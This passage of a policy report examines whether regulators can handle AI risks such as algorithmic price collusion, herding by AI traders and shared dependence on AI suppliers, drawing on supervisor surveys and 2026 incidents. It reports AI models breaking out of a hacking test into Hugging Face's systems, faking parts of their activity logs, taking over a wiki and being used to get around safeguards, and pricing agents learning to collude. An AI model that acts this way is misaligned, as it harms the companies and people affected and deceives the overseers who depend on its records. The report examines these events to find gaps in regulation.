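The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations, which the economists Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu studied as pricing software spread. Where two stations competed locally, profit margins rose only if both had adopted the software. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) treats this as real-world support for the kind of result that Calvano and colleagues found. Assad and colleagues could not see which stations had bought the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in how a station set prices. German stations have to report their prices to the competition authority, so the authority had the data to detect the effect. Most markets have no such reporting, and higher margins alone would not prove an agreement.

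The US rent case was easier to challenge under existing law. The Justice Department and eight states sued RealPage, a software company, in August 2024. They alleged that competing landlords gave it private data on their rents and that its software used the data to recommend prices to all of them. In November 2025 the department proposed a settlement that would limit the use of recent private data from competitors. The authorities could point to a shared supplier and an exchange of confidential information. Fish and colleagues' agents also shared a supplier, since both ran on GPT-4, but they exchanged no confidential information and saw only each other's prices. In either case, a regulator that checked only one firm's prices would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

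### AI traders

In finance, the main fear is herding, in which traders copy each other and amplify rises or falls in prices. Evidence on whether AI agents herd is mixed so far. According to *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on trading agents, experiments at the US Federal Reserve found that language-model agents herded less than people did and relied mostly on their own information. But another study found that models copied analysts' ratings when shown them.

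The Federal Reserve's result is reassuring about one cause of a crash, but it doesn't rule out correlated failure. Agents that ignore each other can still make the same trades if they run on the same model and read the same news. In one simulated market in the survey, agents with similar instructions behaved alike enough that they could affect stability. Reed and colleagues note that a British parliamentary committee has recommended AI-specific stress tests by the end of 2026.

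Trading agents may also learn to collude. Fish and colleagues cite an experiment by Dou, Goldstein and Ji in which trading programs based on Q-learning kept their profits above the competitive level, at other investors' expense. A securities regulator could see the trades and perhaps the profits, but could not tell from those records alone whether the programs had learned to collude or were just good at trading. A bank supervisor would see only the positions of the banks it oversees.

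### Larger groups of agents

Most pricing experiments involve two firms, but some recent simulations are much larger. TwinMarket, described in the survey of trading agents, simulated up to 1,000 AI investors. It reproduced some features of real markets, including extreme price moves and long turbulent periods. Optimistic beliefs also spread from agent to agent until they produced bubbles. A financial stability body such as the US Financial Stability Oversight Council is the most likely to look for this pattern, while a supervisor of one investment firm might see only a client account that was doing well.

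Agents can also divide a market between them. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which firms run by language models chose how much of several products to make. Without communicating, they came to specialise in different products, so each faced less competition. The paper also describes work in which online shopping platforms and sellers separately learned to exploit the biases of customers' AI shopping agents. A consumer regulator might see that people were overpaying, but each company's conduct could look harmless on its own.

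### From simulated markets to real ones

Laboratory markets can show that an effect is possible, and sometimes what causes it, but not how common it is, because the researchers choose the number of firms, the instructions and the length of the game. These markets also leave out most of what might bring prices down, such as new competitors, customers who learn to shop around, and managers who overrule the software.

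Some findings suggest that real markets may be safer. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) notes that there is little evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices, and that some versions of the algorithm don't collude. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) argues that most experiments use nearly identical agents. Its model predicts that high prices are harder to sustain when one firm is less patient than the other, because the impatient firm has more to gain from a quick price cut. This doesn't quite contradict Fish and colleagues, whose result held when the firms' algorithms differed, but it suggests that some kinds of variety matter more than others.

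Collusion could also be worse in real markets. Fish and colleagues report that in a 2026 experiment by the company Andon Labs, language models communicated with each other to collude. Companies are also adopting the technology. Delta Air Lines, for example, uses generative AI to set some of its domestic fares. Fish and colleagues also cite research that found that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. Weaker competition could explain this, but so could software that is better at judging what customers will pay.

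The survey found no study that measured herding among AI trading agents in live markets, although standard measures of herding exist. To use them, a regulator would need to know which trades came from AI agents and, to trace the cause of any herding, which model each agent ran on.

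## Surveys and monitoring by experts and financial supervisors

Financial supervisors have begun to ask firms which AI they use, but most have little data so far. Their experience matters outside finance too, because some of them already have a duty to protect the whole financial system. If they still miss risks from AI, such a duty isn't enough on its own. Outside finance, much of the evidence is what experts and voters think should happen.

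### What experts and voters favour

In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues asked experts to rate 27 measures that developers of the largest models could take. Uuk also led the taxonomy of 13 systemic risks described earlier. The team approached 303 people who work on AI safety, critical infrastructure, democracy, discrimination, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. They chose people for their publications, senior roles and conference work, and found some of them through colleagues' recommendations and their own networks. Seventy-six (25%) replied.

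The experts judged how well each measure would reduce four risks: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democracy, harmful bias, and weapons and other serious threats to public health. The table gives the lowest and highest levels of agreement across the four risks.

| Measure | Experts who agreed it would be effective | Experts who thought it technically feasible |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% | 98% |
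| Risk assessment before release | 70–86% | 99% |
| Outside audit of the model before release | 62–87% | 98% |
| Outside check on how the developer tests its models | 63–83% | 97% |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 66–75% | 99% |
| Limits set by a third party that halt work if a model crosses them | 51–78% | 97% |

The experts also picked the ten measures they would combine. Almost two-thirds included outside audits, which the EU's AI Act doesn't require.

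The ratings are weak evidence about regulators, because Uuk and colleagues told the experts to assume that the law required each measure, that developers carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw it. These assumptions are sensible for comparing measures, but they exclude any capacity gap. "Feasible" meant only that the science was good enough, so a measure could count as feasible even if it was too expensive or no parliament would pass it.

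The sample was also small and probably biased. Only about six of the 76 respondents (7.9%) worked in industry, and people who worry about AI were probably more willing to reply. Even a random sample of 76 would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the survey is weak evidence for the order of the top few measures. Some experts warned that audits alone might not deal with systemic risks, but all 27 measures in the survey apply to one developer at a time, and none is a way of looking for failures across several developers.

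Voters tend to favour a new agency. In 2024 the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation gave American voters arguments for and against a federal AI agency before asking for their opinion. About three-quarters supported it, including a majority of Republicans. This is better evidence than most polls, which ask people about something they may never have considered.

Opinion polls can show whether the public would support a new agency, and the expert survey gives some idea of what rules it might need. Neither can show whether existing regulators lack the necessary powers, which depends on statutes. A yes-or-no question about a new agency also doesn't show whether people would rather strengthen an existing regulator.

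### What financial supervisors count

The best account of what supervisors know is the Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025). The board coordinates national financial authorities but can't give them binding orders. In early 2025 it surveyed its members and received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation.

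A large majority collected data on firms' use of AI, usually through surveys that firms could ignore. Fewer than half did so every year, and none did so more often. They knew much less about the risks:

- **Dependence on suppliers.** Many authorities asked whether firms used AI from outside suppliers. Few asked how critical it was, and there was little sign that any had studied in depth how easily a firm could switch.
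- **Cyber risk.** Many collected reports of cyber incidents in general, but they found it hard to pick out the part that AI played.
- **Correlated behaviour.** Only a few collected anything. No direct measure existed, such as stress test results or data on how AI models interact.

Some of the obstacles were basic. When banks buy a model and modify it, one may report it as the supplier's model and another as its own. Authorities also mentioned cost, a lack of skills, and the difficulty of monitoring AI companies that financial regulation doesn't cover. All but the last are capacity gaps. A bank supervisor can normally make a bank explain what software it uses, but it needs staff to write the question, check the answers and combine them.

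The board suggested counting how many institutions use each popular model. That would be a good start on the ten-lender problem, but supervisors would also need to know what each firm uses the model for. Cheng, Lin and Zhao took a less direct approach in a working paper the board cites, studying what happens to markets when ChatGPT stops working. Outages coincided with changes in trading volume, the volatility of returns and the gap between buying and selling prices. So a fair number of investors probably already depend on the same product, although that isn't evidence of harm. The board has found little evidence so far that AI makes markets move together.

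The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), a larger survey, found even less monitoring. It covered 628 organisations between October 2025 and January 2026, including 130 central banks and other financial regulators, about 115 to 120 of which answered each question about data.

| What the regulator collects data on | Collects now | Plans to within two years | No plans |
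|---|---|---|---|
| How much firms use AI | 24% | 34% | 43% |
| Dependence on AI suppliers | 18% | 37% | 45% |
| Cyber risks related to AI | 13% | 43% | 44% |
| Discrimination or exclusion by AI | 5% | 36% | 59% |
| Market correlations caused by AI | 5% | 37% | 57% |

The 24% in the first row seems to contradict the Financial Stability Board's "large majority". This is probably because the board's members mostly come from big economies and financial centres, while 61% of the regulators in the Cambridge survey were in emerging and developing economies. Both surveys found that hardly anyone is looking at correlations (the 5% represents six regulators).

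Regulators also didn't seem very worried about correlations. When the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance asked about the main risks, 20% of regulators chose market herding and 59% chose cyber and operational resilience. That fits Biber's theory about goals that are hard to measure, but it may also be a reasonable judgement about where the evidence is stronger.

### How many firms use the same model

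In the Cambridge survey, 69% of respondents (423 of the 615 who answered) used OpenAI's models. This total combines financial firms, AI vendors and regulators, so the results for each group are more informative.

| Group | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic | No general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All financial firms | 76% | 57% | 35% | 5% |
| Financial technology firms | 85% | 64% | 42% | 2% |
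| Traditional institutions, such as banks | 64% | 47% | 24% | 9% |
| Regulators | 48% | 22% | 12% | 24% |

The chance that two of the financial firms picked at random both used OpenAI is about 58% (0.76²). But respondents could name several suppliers, and a firm that uses OpenAI to draft emails counts the same as one that uses it for trading, so the figures measure use rather than dependence. Participation was also voluntary and many of the firms were small, so the sample isn't a good guide to the large banks whose failure would matter most.

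The most common uses were largely internal, such as automating office processes (79% of firms had at least a pilot) and writing software (75%). This suggests that the most immediate danger from a shared model is a flaw or outage that affects many firms' code and back offices at once. The risk that many lenders reject the same borrowers looks less immediate because, although 54% of firms had at least a pilot in credit risk modelling, the survey doesn't show how many of those projects used a general-purpose model.

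Financial firms in Britain are growing more dependent on AI suppliers. The Financial Stability Board, citing surveys by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), reports that suppliers provided 33% of firms' AI uses in 2024, up from 17% in 2022. The top three model suppliers made up 44% of all the model suppliers that firms named in 2024, up from 18% in 2022. Firms rated only about 16% of the supplied uses as highly important to their business, so most failures in 2024 would have been only a nuisance. That may have changed, since by early 2026 just over half of the firms in the Cambridge survey were at least testing AI agents.

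Regulators' own reliance on OpenAI gets too little attention. If a bank and its supervisor use the same model, the supervisor may miss the same errors when checking the bank's work.

### Reaching the suppliers

Financial regulators have traditionally dealt with suppliers indirectly, by holding a bank responsible for whatever it buys, but a liable bank still can't repair an AI developer's model. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that 38% of regulators wanted the financial firm to bear the main responsibility for AI, compared with 18% of financial firms and 16% of AI vendors. Most of the remaining firms and vendors wanted to decide case by case or share the liability.

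The UK and the EU have therefore given financial regulators some direct power over technology suppliers. In the UK, the Treasury can designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England and the FCA can set standards for the services a supplier sells to financial firms, demand information from it and give it instructions, but only after the Treasury has designated it. These rules took effect in January 2025. A year later, the House of Commons Treasury Committee complained that the Treasury hadn't designated any companies, and urged it to designate the AI and cloud suppliers that finance depends on most.

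The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. The three EU financial supervisory authorities use these registers to decide which suppliers are critical. They can inspect a critical supplier and recommend changes, but they can't order it to make them. As a last resort, national regulators can tell banks to stop using the supplier.

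The first EU list, from November 2025, named 19 companies. It included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all develop AI too, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. So supervisors could oversee some AI developers, but only because those companies also sell cloud services.

Both regimes may miss two kinds of risk even if they designate a specialist AI developer. First, a contract register won't show every shared model. The Financial Stability Board notes that firms often use pre-trained models without a formal contract, and a firm may not know which model a supplier has built into its product. Second, the rules mainly deal with outages and cyberattacks. They may miss a model that leads every lender to reject the same people, because this can happen without an operational failure.

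### Testing the whole system

The Treasury Committee also criticised the Bank of England, the FCA and the Treasury for waiting to see what happens, and recommended stress tests designed for AI. In an ordinary stress test, a central bank describes an imaginary recession and each bank works out how much it would lose. The scenario in an AI stress test could be that a popular model stops working for a week, or that it misreads the same piece of news for hundreds of traders.

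The firms' reactions to each other would matter at least as much as their first losses. In a 2024 exercise that covered banks and other financial firms, the Bank of England let participants change their strategies as the simulated crisis developed. Tests like these could let a supervisor measure correlated failure, and the Bank probably doesn't need a new mandate to run them. For these tests, firms would need to know which models each of their systems runs on.

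### Supervisors' own AI

In *How authorities should tackle AI challenges*, Danielsson, the director of the Systemic Risk Centre at the London School of Economics, draws on his research with the economist Andreas Uthemann. He argues that AI helps financial authorities do their job but also undermines their control. It can process far more data than their staff and could let authorities watch markets in real time, but private firms are adopting it faster.

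Roughly, his account is that when banks fear for their survival, the first to sell loses least. AI systems can detect trouble and act on it within minutes, and each may treat another's sales as confirmation that something is wrong. Banks are more likely to react in the same way if many of them bought similar systems from the same few suppliers. A crisis that used to take days could be nearly over before supervisors arrange to meet. In normal times, the same systems smooth out small fluctuations, so markets might look calmer than before. A supervisor who watched daily price movements could then be falsely reassured.

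Danielsson also thinks that AI weakens the usual threats, since fines and lost bonuses don't deter an algorithm. This seems overstated, because the bank's owners and managers still care about fines, and they choose the software. His argument about speed is stronger, but he doesn't estimate how likely such a crisis is, and experiments have so far given mixed results on whether AI traders herd.

Most of his remedies aim to build the authorities' capacity. He recommends that they build AI into their main supervisory work instead of leaving it to the IT department, connect their systems directly to those of banks, and prepare emergency lending that can start automatically. He also suggests that authorities in different countries train a shared model while each keeps its own data private. That would get round legal limits on data sharing, but it could create a monoculture among supervisors, who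 might all miss the same warning sign.

In the Cambridge survey, 81% of regulators were still exploring or piloting AI, or had barely started. A lack of training was a main obstacle to using it for 48% of regulators, and a lack of skilled people was one for 47%. In rich countries, 33% of regulators used AI widely, compared with 10% in poorer ones. Regulators reported these figures themselves, and those who want bigger budgets have a reason to mention shortages. Still, 24% use no general-purpose model, which must make it harder for them to understand the firms that do. A new agency would have to recruit from the same small pool of experts.

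### Risks that start outside finance

More staff won't help financial authorities with a risk they have no power over. On August 31, 2026, the Financial Stability Board published a letter from its chair, Andrew Bailey, who is also governor of the Bank of England, to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors (Financial Stability Board, 2026). He wrote that the most immediate concern about frontier models was their effect on cyber risk. He told firms and their suppliers to prepare for attacks that disrupt many firms at once, according to *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* (Martin, 2026). He also warned that many countries lack safeguards on how companies develop and release advanced models.

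Bailey asked governments to support safe release, and promised only that the Financial Stability Board would see what it could do "within its mandate and expertise". The board's own guidance covers only finance. In June 2026 it consulted on sound practices for financial institutions that use AI, and in November *Financial Stability Board sets out 12 'sound practices'* (Hodge, 2026) reported that it had issued 12 of them. These practices can help a bank use AI more carefully, but they don't cover when a model is safe enough for a developer to release.

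British authorities have the same problem. According to Insurance Journal's *UK Firms Should Take Steps to Limit Risks From Frontier AI Models* (2026), the Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA warned in May that frontier models could already outperform a skilled human attacker while working faster and at lower cost, and told firms to plan for this. Designating a developer as a critical third party would give the regulators a say over the services it sells to banks, but it wouldn't let them delay the release of a model that criminals could use against banks. The developer also might not sell anything to banks.

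This is a power gap for financial regulators, but it is a gap for the country as a whole only if no other body can act. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, but the UK has no equivalent power.

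## What regulators could do in the AI incidents of 2026

Four events in 2026 tested regulators' existing powers. OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems, the US government restricted or delayed the newest models of two developers, a chatbot made sexual images of real people on X, and AI developers found weaknesses in cryptography. Cases like these can show how a rule worked once, which is impossible to learn from the statute alone, but not how often a rule fails, because nobody knows how many similar events companies have kept private.

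### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, the models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16 without knowing whose models were responsible, and OpenAI said on July 21 that they were its own. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

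Nobody was hurt and the known damage was small, so the question for regulators was whether any law required anyone to report a serious warning sign. Four sets of rules might have.

| Rule | Who has to report | What triggers the duty | Did it apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The developer | A "critical safety incident" | No, according to state officials |
| US critical-infrastructure incident law (CIRCIA) | The victim, if it belongs to critical infrastructure | A substantial cyber incident | No, because the final rule wasn't ready |
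| EU AI Act | The developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | A "serious incident" | Unclear, probably not |
| EU and UK data protection law | The organisation responsible for the data | A breach of personal data | Only if the intruder reached personal data |

SB 53 is the California law on frontier developers described earlier. It gives a developer 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident, and it recognises four kinds. Three require actual harm, such as an injury or death after a developer loses control of a model. The fourth doesn't, and Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, break it into conditions that must all be met:

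1. The model used deception against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring.
2. It did so outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour.
3. The way it did so shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Arnold and Llerena thought the first two conditions were arguably met. The models got around their restrictions, but it wasn't clear in July whether they had tried to hide it. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking in a closed environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company. The third condition is the hardest to meet, because the break-in fell far short of the mass casualties or billion-dollar damage that the law counts as a catastrophe.

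KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* interprets the second condition differently, treating the law as excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's interpretation is closer to the law's wording, which excludes only tests designed to produce the deceptive behaviour.

State officials decided that the law didn't apply. At a hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. Later that month, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an inquiry that found the models had faked parts of their own activity logs. This finding makes it easier to argue that there was deception, but it does little to show that the third condition was met.

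This is a power gap because the office is responsible for receiving reports of safety incidents, but the event fell outside the legal definition of one. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so their laws have the same gap. Arnold and Llerena also point out that officials would often need a report to find out whether a model had deceived its developer, but the developer has to report only if the model did so. Even a compulsory report has to contain little more than the date and a short summary.

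CIRCIA, which Congress passed in 2022, didn't apply because its reporting rule wasn't final. The law tells the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to write a rule requiring critical infrastructure companies to report substantial incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. The final rule was due in autumn 2025. Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026) reported in July that the agency was nearly finished, but *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) found that the rule was still waiting for White House review as of November 10.

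A finished reporting rule might not have helped much. *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026) explains that the duty to report falls on companies that become victims. Hugging Face, which didn't yet know who had attacked it, would have had to report only if it counted as critical infrastructure. OpenAI would have had nothing to report under this law.

### Whether the EU's definition covers a test

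The EU's AI Act suits the case better because it requires the developer to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". But an incident counts as serious only if it leads, directly or indirectly, to death, to serious harm to health, property or the environment, to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or to a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) concluded in July that whether the case met this definition would depend on facts still under investigation. The European Commission's draft guidance on the definition (2025) covers high-risk AI systems but not the reporting duty for general-purpose models.

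The second obstacle is that the Act mostly does not cover testing before a model goes on the market. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters argues that the break-in therefore probably fell outside the reporting duty. He calls the gap structural because developers run their most demanding tests before release.

His argument is strong for one of the models involved, an internal research model that OpenAI never released and held chiefly responsible. It is weaker for another, GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI put on general release on July 9, before the break-in around the weekend of July 11. A regulator could argue that GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the market, but OpenAI could answer that the version in the test, which ran with some safeguards switched off, was not the version it sold. Nobody seems to have settled who would be right.

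The European Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models did not begin until August 2, about two weeks after Hugging Face's announcement. Fortune (2026) reported that the AI Office was then adding 38 people to monitor AI companies.

In September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had reported a separate incident, in which its agents had taken over a disused German wiki for about two months. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that nobody had shown any measurable harm, and that neither side explained which obligation the report was meant to meet. The Commission also wouldn't say when it had received the report, though the reporting duty limits delay. Developers may therefore report events they have no clear duty to report, but the AI Office can't rely on them to do so.

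A better definition wouldn't help when a developer fails to notice an incident and so can't report it. In the wiki case, outside researchers discovered the takeover. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI connected the attack to its own test only after the victim had gone public, although it had detected irregular activity as early as May.

### Who could investigate

Prosecutors had no easy case under criminal law either. HSF Kramer points out that the main offence in Britain's Computer Misuse Act applies only to a person who intends to gain access and knows that it is unauthorised. OpenAI told its models to hack inside a test and, by its own account, didn't foresee that they would attack another company. A claim for compensation looks simpler, since a court could consider whether OpenAI had designed and supervised the test carefully enough.

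Most of what the public knows comes from OpenAI and from people it chose to give access. METR and Redwood Research could examine only 18 days of activity, from June 26 to July 13. They agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to investigate how well its safeguards had worked or how it had responded. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced his own investigation, which doesn't require an invitation from OpenAI. Küsters compares the situation with aviation, where independent accident investigators cover test flights as well as commercial ones.

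Other developers soon reported similar incidents. On July 31, Anthropic said its models had hacked into three organisations during testing, and Meta disclosed unauthorised access by its agents. These disclosures cannot be used to calculate a failure rate, and a developer that disclosed nothing may still have had incidents. The companies that look hardest for problems and publish what they find will appear to have the most.

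### How Washington restricted Fable and Mythos

The US government had already shown that it could get a model taken off the market within hours. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, its two newest and most powerful models. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

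According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. It said the method had revealed only a few minor software flaws, all already known, which other public models could also find.

The administration saw the same evidence very differently. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, as saying that the method made a "cyber weapon" operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. No independent body published a test that could have settled the disagreement.

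Commerce had used an "is informed" letter, which needs no public consultation. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation meant to keep American technology from the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. But the letter applied to every foreign national, so even a Canadian with no military or intelligence ties needed a licence.

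It is also doubtful that using a model counts as an export. A user sends a question and gets an answer, while the model's weights stay on the company's servers. The Commerce Department advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export if the underlying technology was not transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that the law did not already cover it.

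Commerce could reply that access may give away some of the technology, because a foreign company can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing, because the same rules let companies release the machine-readable form of a program to foreigners in the United States, even though someone could work out the original code from it with enough effort. Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government. He calls the legal framework plausible on its face and suggests that some of a model's answers might themselves be controlled technology.

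No court decided the question. A legal software company with employees in Canada sued on June 23 but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Commerce let some American organisations use Mythos again on June 26 and withdrew all the controls on June 30. The law firm Steptoe says that, in return, Anthropic promised to look for weaknesses in its own security, plan later releases with officials and tell them when people misused its models. Commerce's AI testers also checked a new safety filter.

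### The request to OpenAI

While those restrictions were in force, the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of customers. OpenAI submitted customers' names to the government, which gave feedback on them.

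The request cited no statute, and OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary. On June 2, President Trump had ordered agencies to design a voluntary review within 60 days, so the review didn't exist yet. After the Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran more tests, OpenAI announced on July 7 that it would release the model to everyone on July 9. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a White House official said of government approval, "No such permission is required or granted."

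Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, quote Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, who called the arrangement "effectively a backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, complained that it had no consistent rules. A licensing law would normally specify which models need approval, what evidence a company must provide, how long a decision may take and how to appeal, but OpenAI had none of this information. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, saw the request as a sign that the government hadn't just singled out Anthropic.

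The White House was right that OpenAI had no legal duty to wait. But OpenAI had just seen Anthropic lose its two best models for refusing a similar request, so "voluntary" is only partly accurate. Anthropic didn't object in principle to the government blocking a dangerous model, but it wanted a statute with a fair and transparent process.

These events suggest that existing authorities can do something about a frontier model, but they also show a gap in those authorities' powers. Export law concerns foreigners, and it removed Fable from American users only because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign. A company that checked its users' nationality could have kept selling to Americans, however dangerous the model was.

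The restrictions also applied to release, whereas OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. The government had delayed the release of GPT-5.6 for about two weeks and tested it, while OpenAI ran its own hacking tests during the same weeks. One of the models that broke in was GPT-5.6, which officials had just examined.

### Grok's images on X

Regulators had much clearer powers over Grok, the chatbot on X. From late December 2025, users asked it to undress women, and sometimes children, in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days. Authorities in several countries responded within weeks.

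| Date in 2026 | Authority | Action |
|---|---|---|
| January 5 | Ofcom, the UK communications regulator | Asked X to explain itself by January 9 |
| January 8 | European Commission | Ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok |
| January 10–11 | Indonesia and Malaysia | Blocked Grok temporarily |
| January 12 | Ofcom | Opened a formal investigation under the Online Safety Act |
| January 14 | California's attorney general | Opened an investigation |
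| January 26 | European Commission | Opened a formal investigation under the Digital Services Act |
| February 3 | The UK data protection regulator | Opened an investigation into the use of personal data |

X limited Grok's image tool to paying users on January 9. On January 14, nine days after Ofcom first contacted the company, X said it would stop Grok from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothes. No regulator had yet made a finding against X. The threat of large fines probably helped, since Ofcom can fine a platform up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. But X also faced blocks in two countries and a great deal of public anger, and we can't tell from this case which of these pressures mattered most.

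Formal enforcement is much slower. The Commission opened an earlier investigation of X under the Digital Services Act in December 2023 and took two years to impose its first fine, of €120 million. The Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks of important new features before launching them. That duty might have prevented the harm, but the Commission began to examine whether X had fulfilled it only after the images had spread. The delay seems to reflect a lack of capacity more than a lack of powers.

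Britain had a smaller gap in its regulatory powers, because Ofcom's investigation couldn't extend to the standalone Grok service. Parliament and the EU responded by changing existing laws, through the Crime and Policing Act and the EU's ban on systems that make such images, and neither needed a new agency. It helped that the harm was easy to see and that the victims could identify themselves, but neither would be true of a slow loss of trust in public information.

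### The cryptographic findings

The last case was still developing in early December 2026. Banks, hospitals and governments rely on the same few cryptographic standards, so a serious weakness in one standard could expose all these institutions at once. AI models have become good at finding such weaknesses.

On November 30, Anthropic published some of its results in four papers on lattice cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. The papers included a new attack. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack doesn't break the current US standards. NIST, the US standards agency, said on December 3 that it remained confident in them.

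Other findings remain unpublished. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reported that they concerned cryptography now in use and had led US officials to urge a faster move to newer systems, although the officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat". OpenAI and Anthropic had told the government about weaknesses they had found. According to a New York Times report summarised by Digg in *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research* (2026), the National Security Agency asked both companies to pause this research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency.

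The companies did only part of this, at least in public. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), published on December 5, they said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

Several agencies had relevant responsibilities. NIST sets cryptographic standards, and the National Security Agency (NSA) protects the government's most sensitive systems. But neither licenses private research, and the NSA made a request, not an order. The Commerce Department could perhaps have restricted what the companies shared with foreigners, but court rulings on encryption software in the 1990s would have made it harder to prevent publication. This looks like a power gap, though nobody has tested it.

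Requests let officials act quickly without telling attackers where to look, which would be difficult in a public licensing process. But the arrangement depends on each company's consent, and a developer that hasn't joined it can make the same discovery. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay within one country or a few labs. The National Security Agency also has mixed interests, because it protects American communications but spies on foreign ones, and an unrepaired weakness can help it spy.

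## Arguments for extending a mandate and for creating a new body

No US agency clearly had the power to stop the cryptographic research of 2026, and the one that asked for a pause had mixed interests. Congress could give that power to an existing agency or create a new body to hold it. Scholars have proposed several criteria for choosing between the two. Most wrote before today's general-purpose models existed, and some were explaining what governments do rather than what they should do.

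### Why governments create new bodies last

Jupille, Mattli and Snidal, in *Institutional Choice and Global Commerce*, studied how states have dealt with trade problems since the nineteenth century. They describe four options, which states normally consider in this order:

1. **Use** the obvious existing institution. Governments take a new virus to the World Health Organization, for example.
2. **Select** one of several existing institutions. A North American trade dispute could go to a regional body or to the World Trade Organization.
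3. **Change** an institution's basic rules, as European Union members do when they revise their treaties.
4. **Create** a new institution, as states did after the Second World War with the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund.

The same sequence works inside a country. A regulator can use its existing powers, several regulators can decide which of them should lead, and a legislature can amend a mandate or write a new one.

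Jupille and colleagues assume that governments don't have enough information to compare all four options and choose the best. Instead, governments start with the arrangement they have, and consider the next option only when the current one clearly isn't good enough. Changing or creating an institution is also riskier and more expensive than using an existing one. Creation is therefore rare, and most likely after a breakdown or a major crisis. American drug regulation grew in a similar way. The lawyer Andrew Tutt points out in his essay *An FDA for Algorithms* (2016) that the United States created the FDA and widened its powers after several tragedies.

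The sequence works well when failure is easy to see, because a government can try the cheap options first and move on if they fail. It works badly for the ten lenders or for a slow loss of public trust, where the existing arrangement may look good enough only because nobody measures what it misses.

### Coordinating the agencies that already exist

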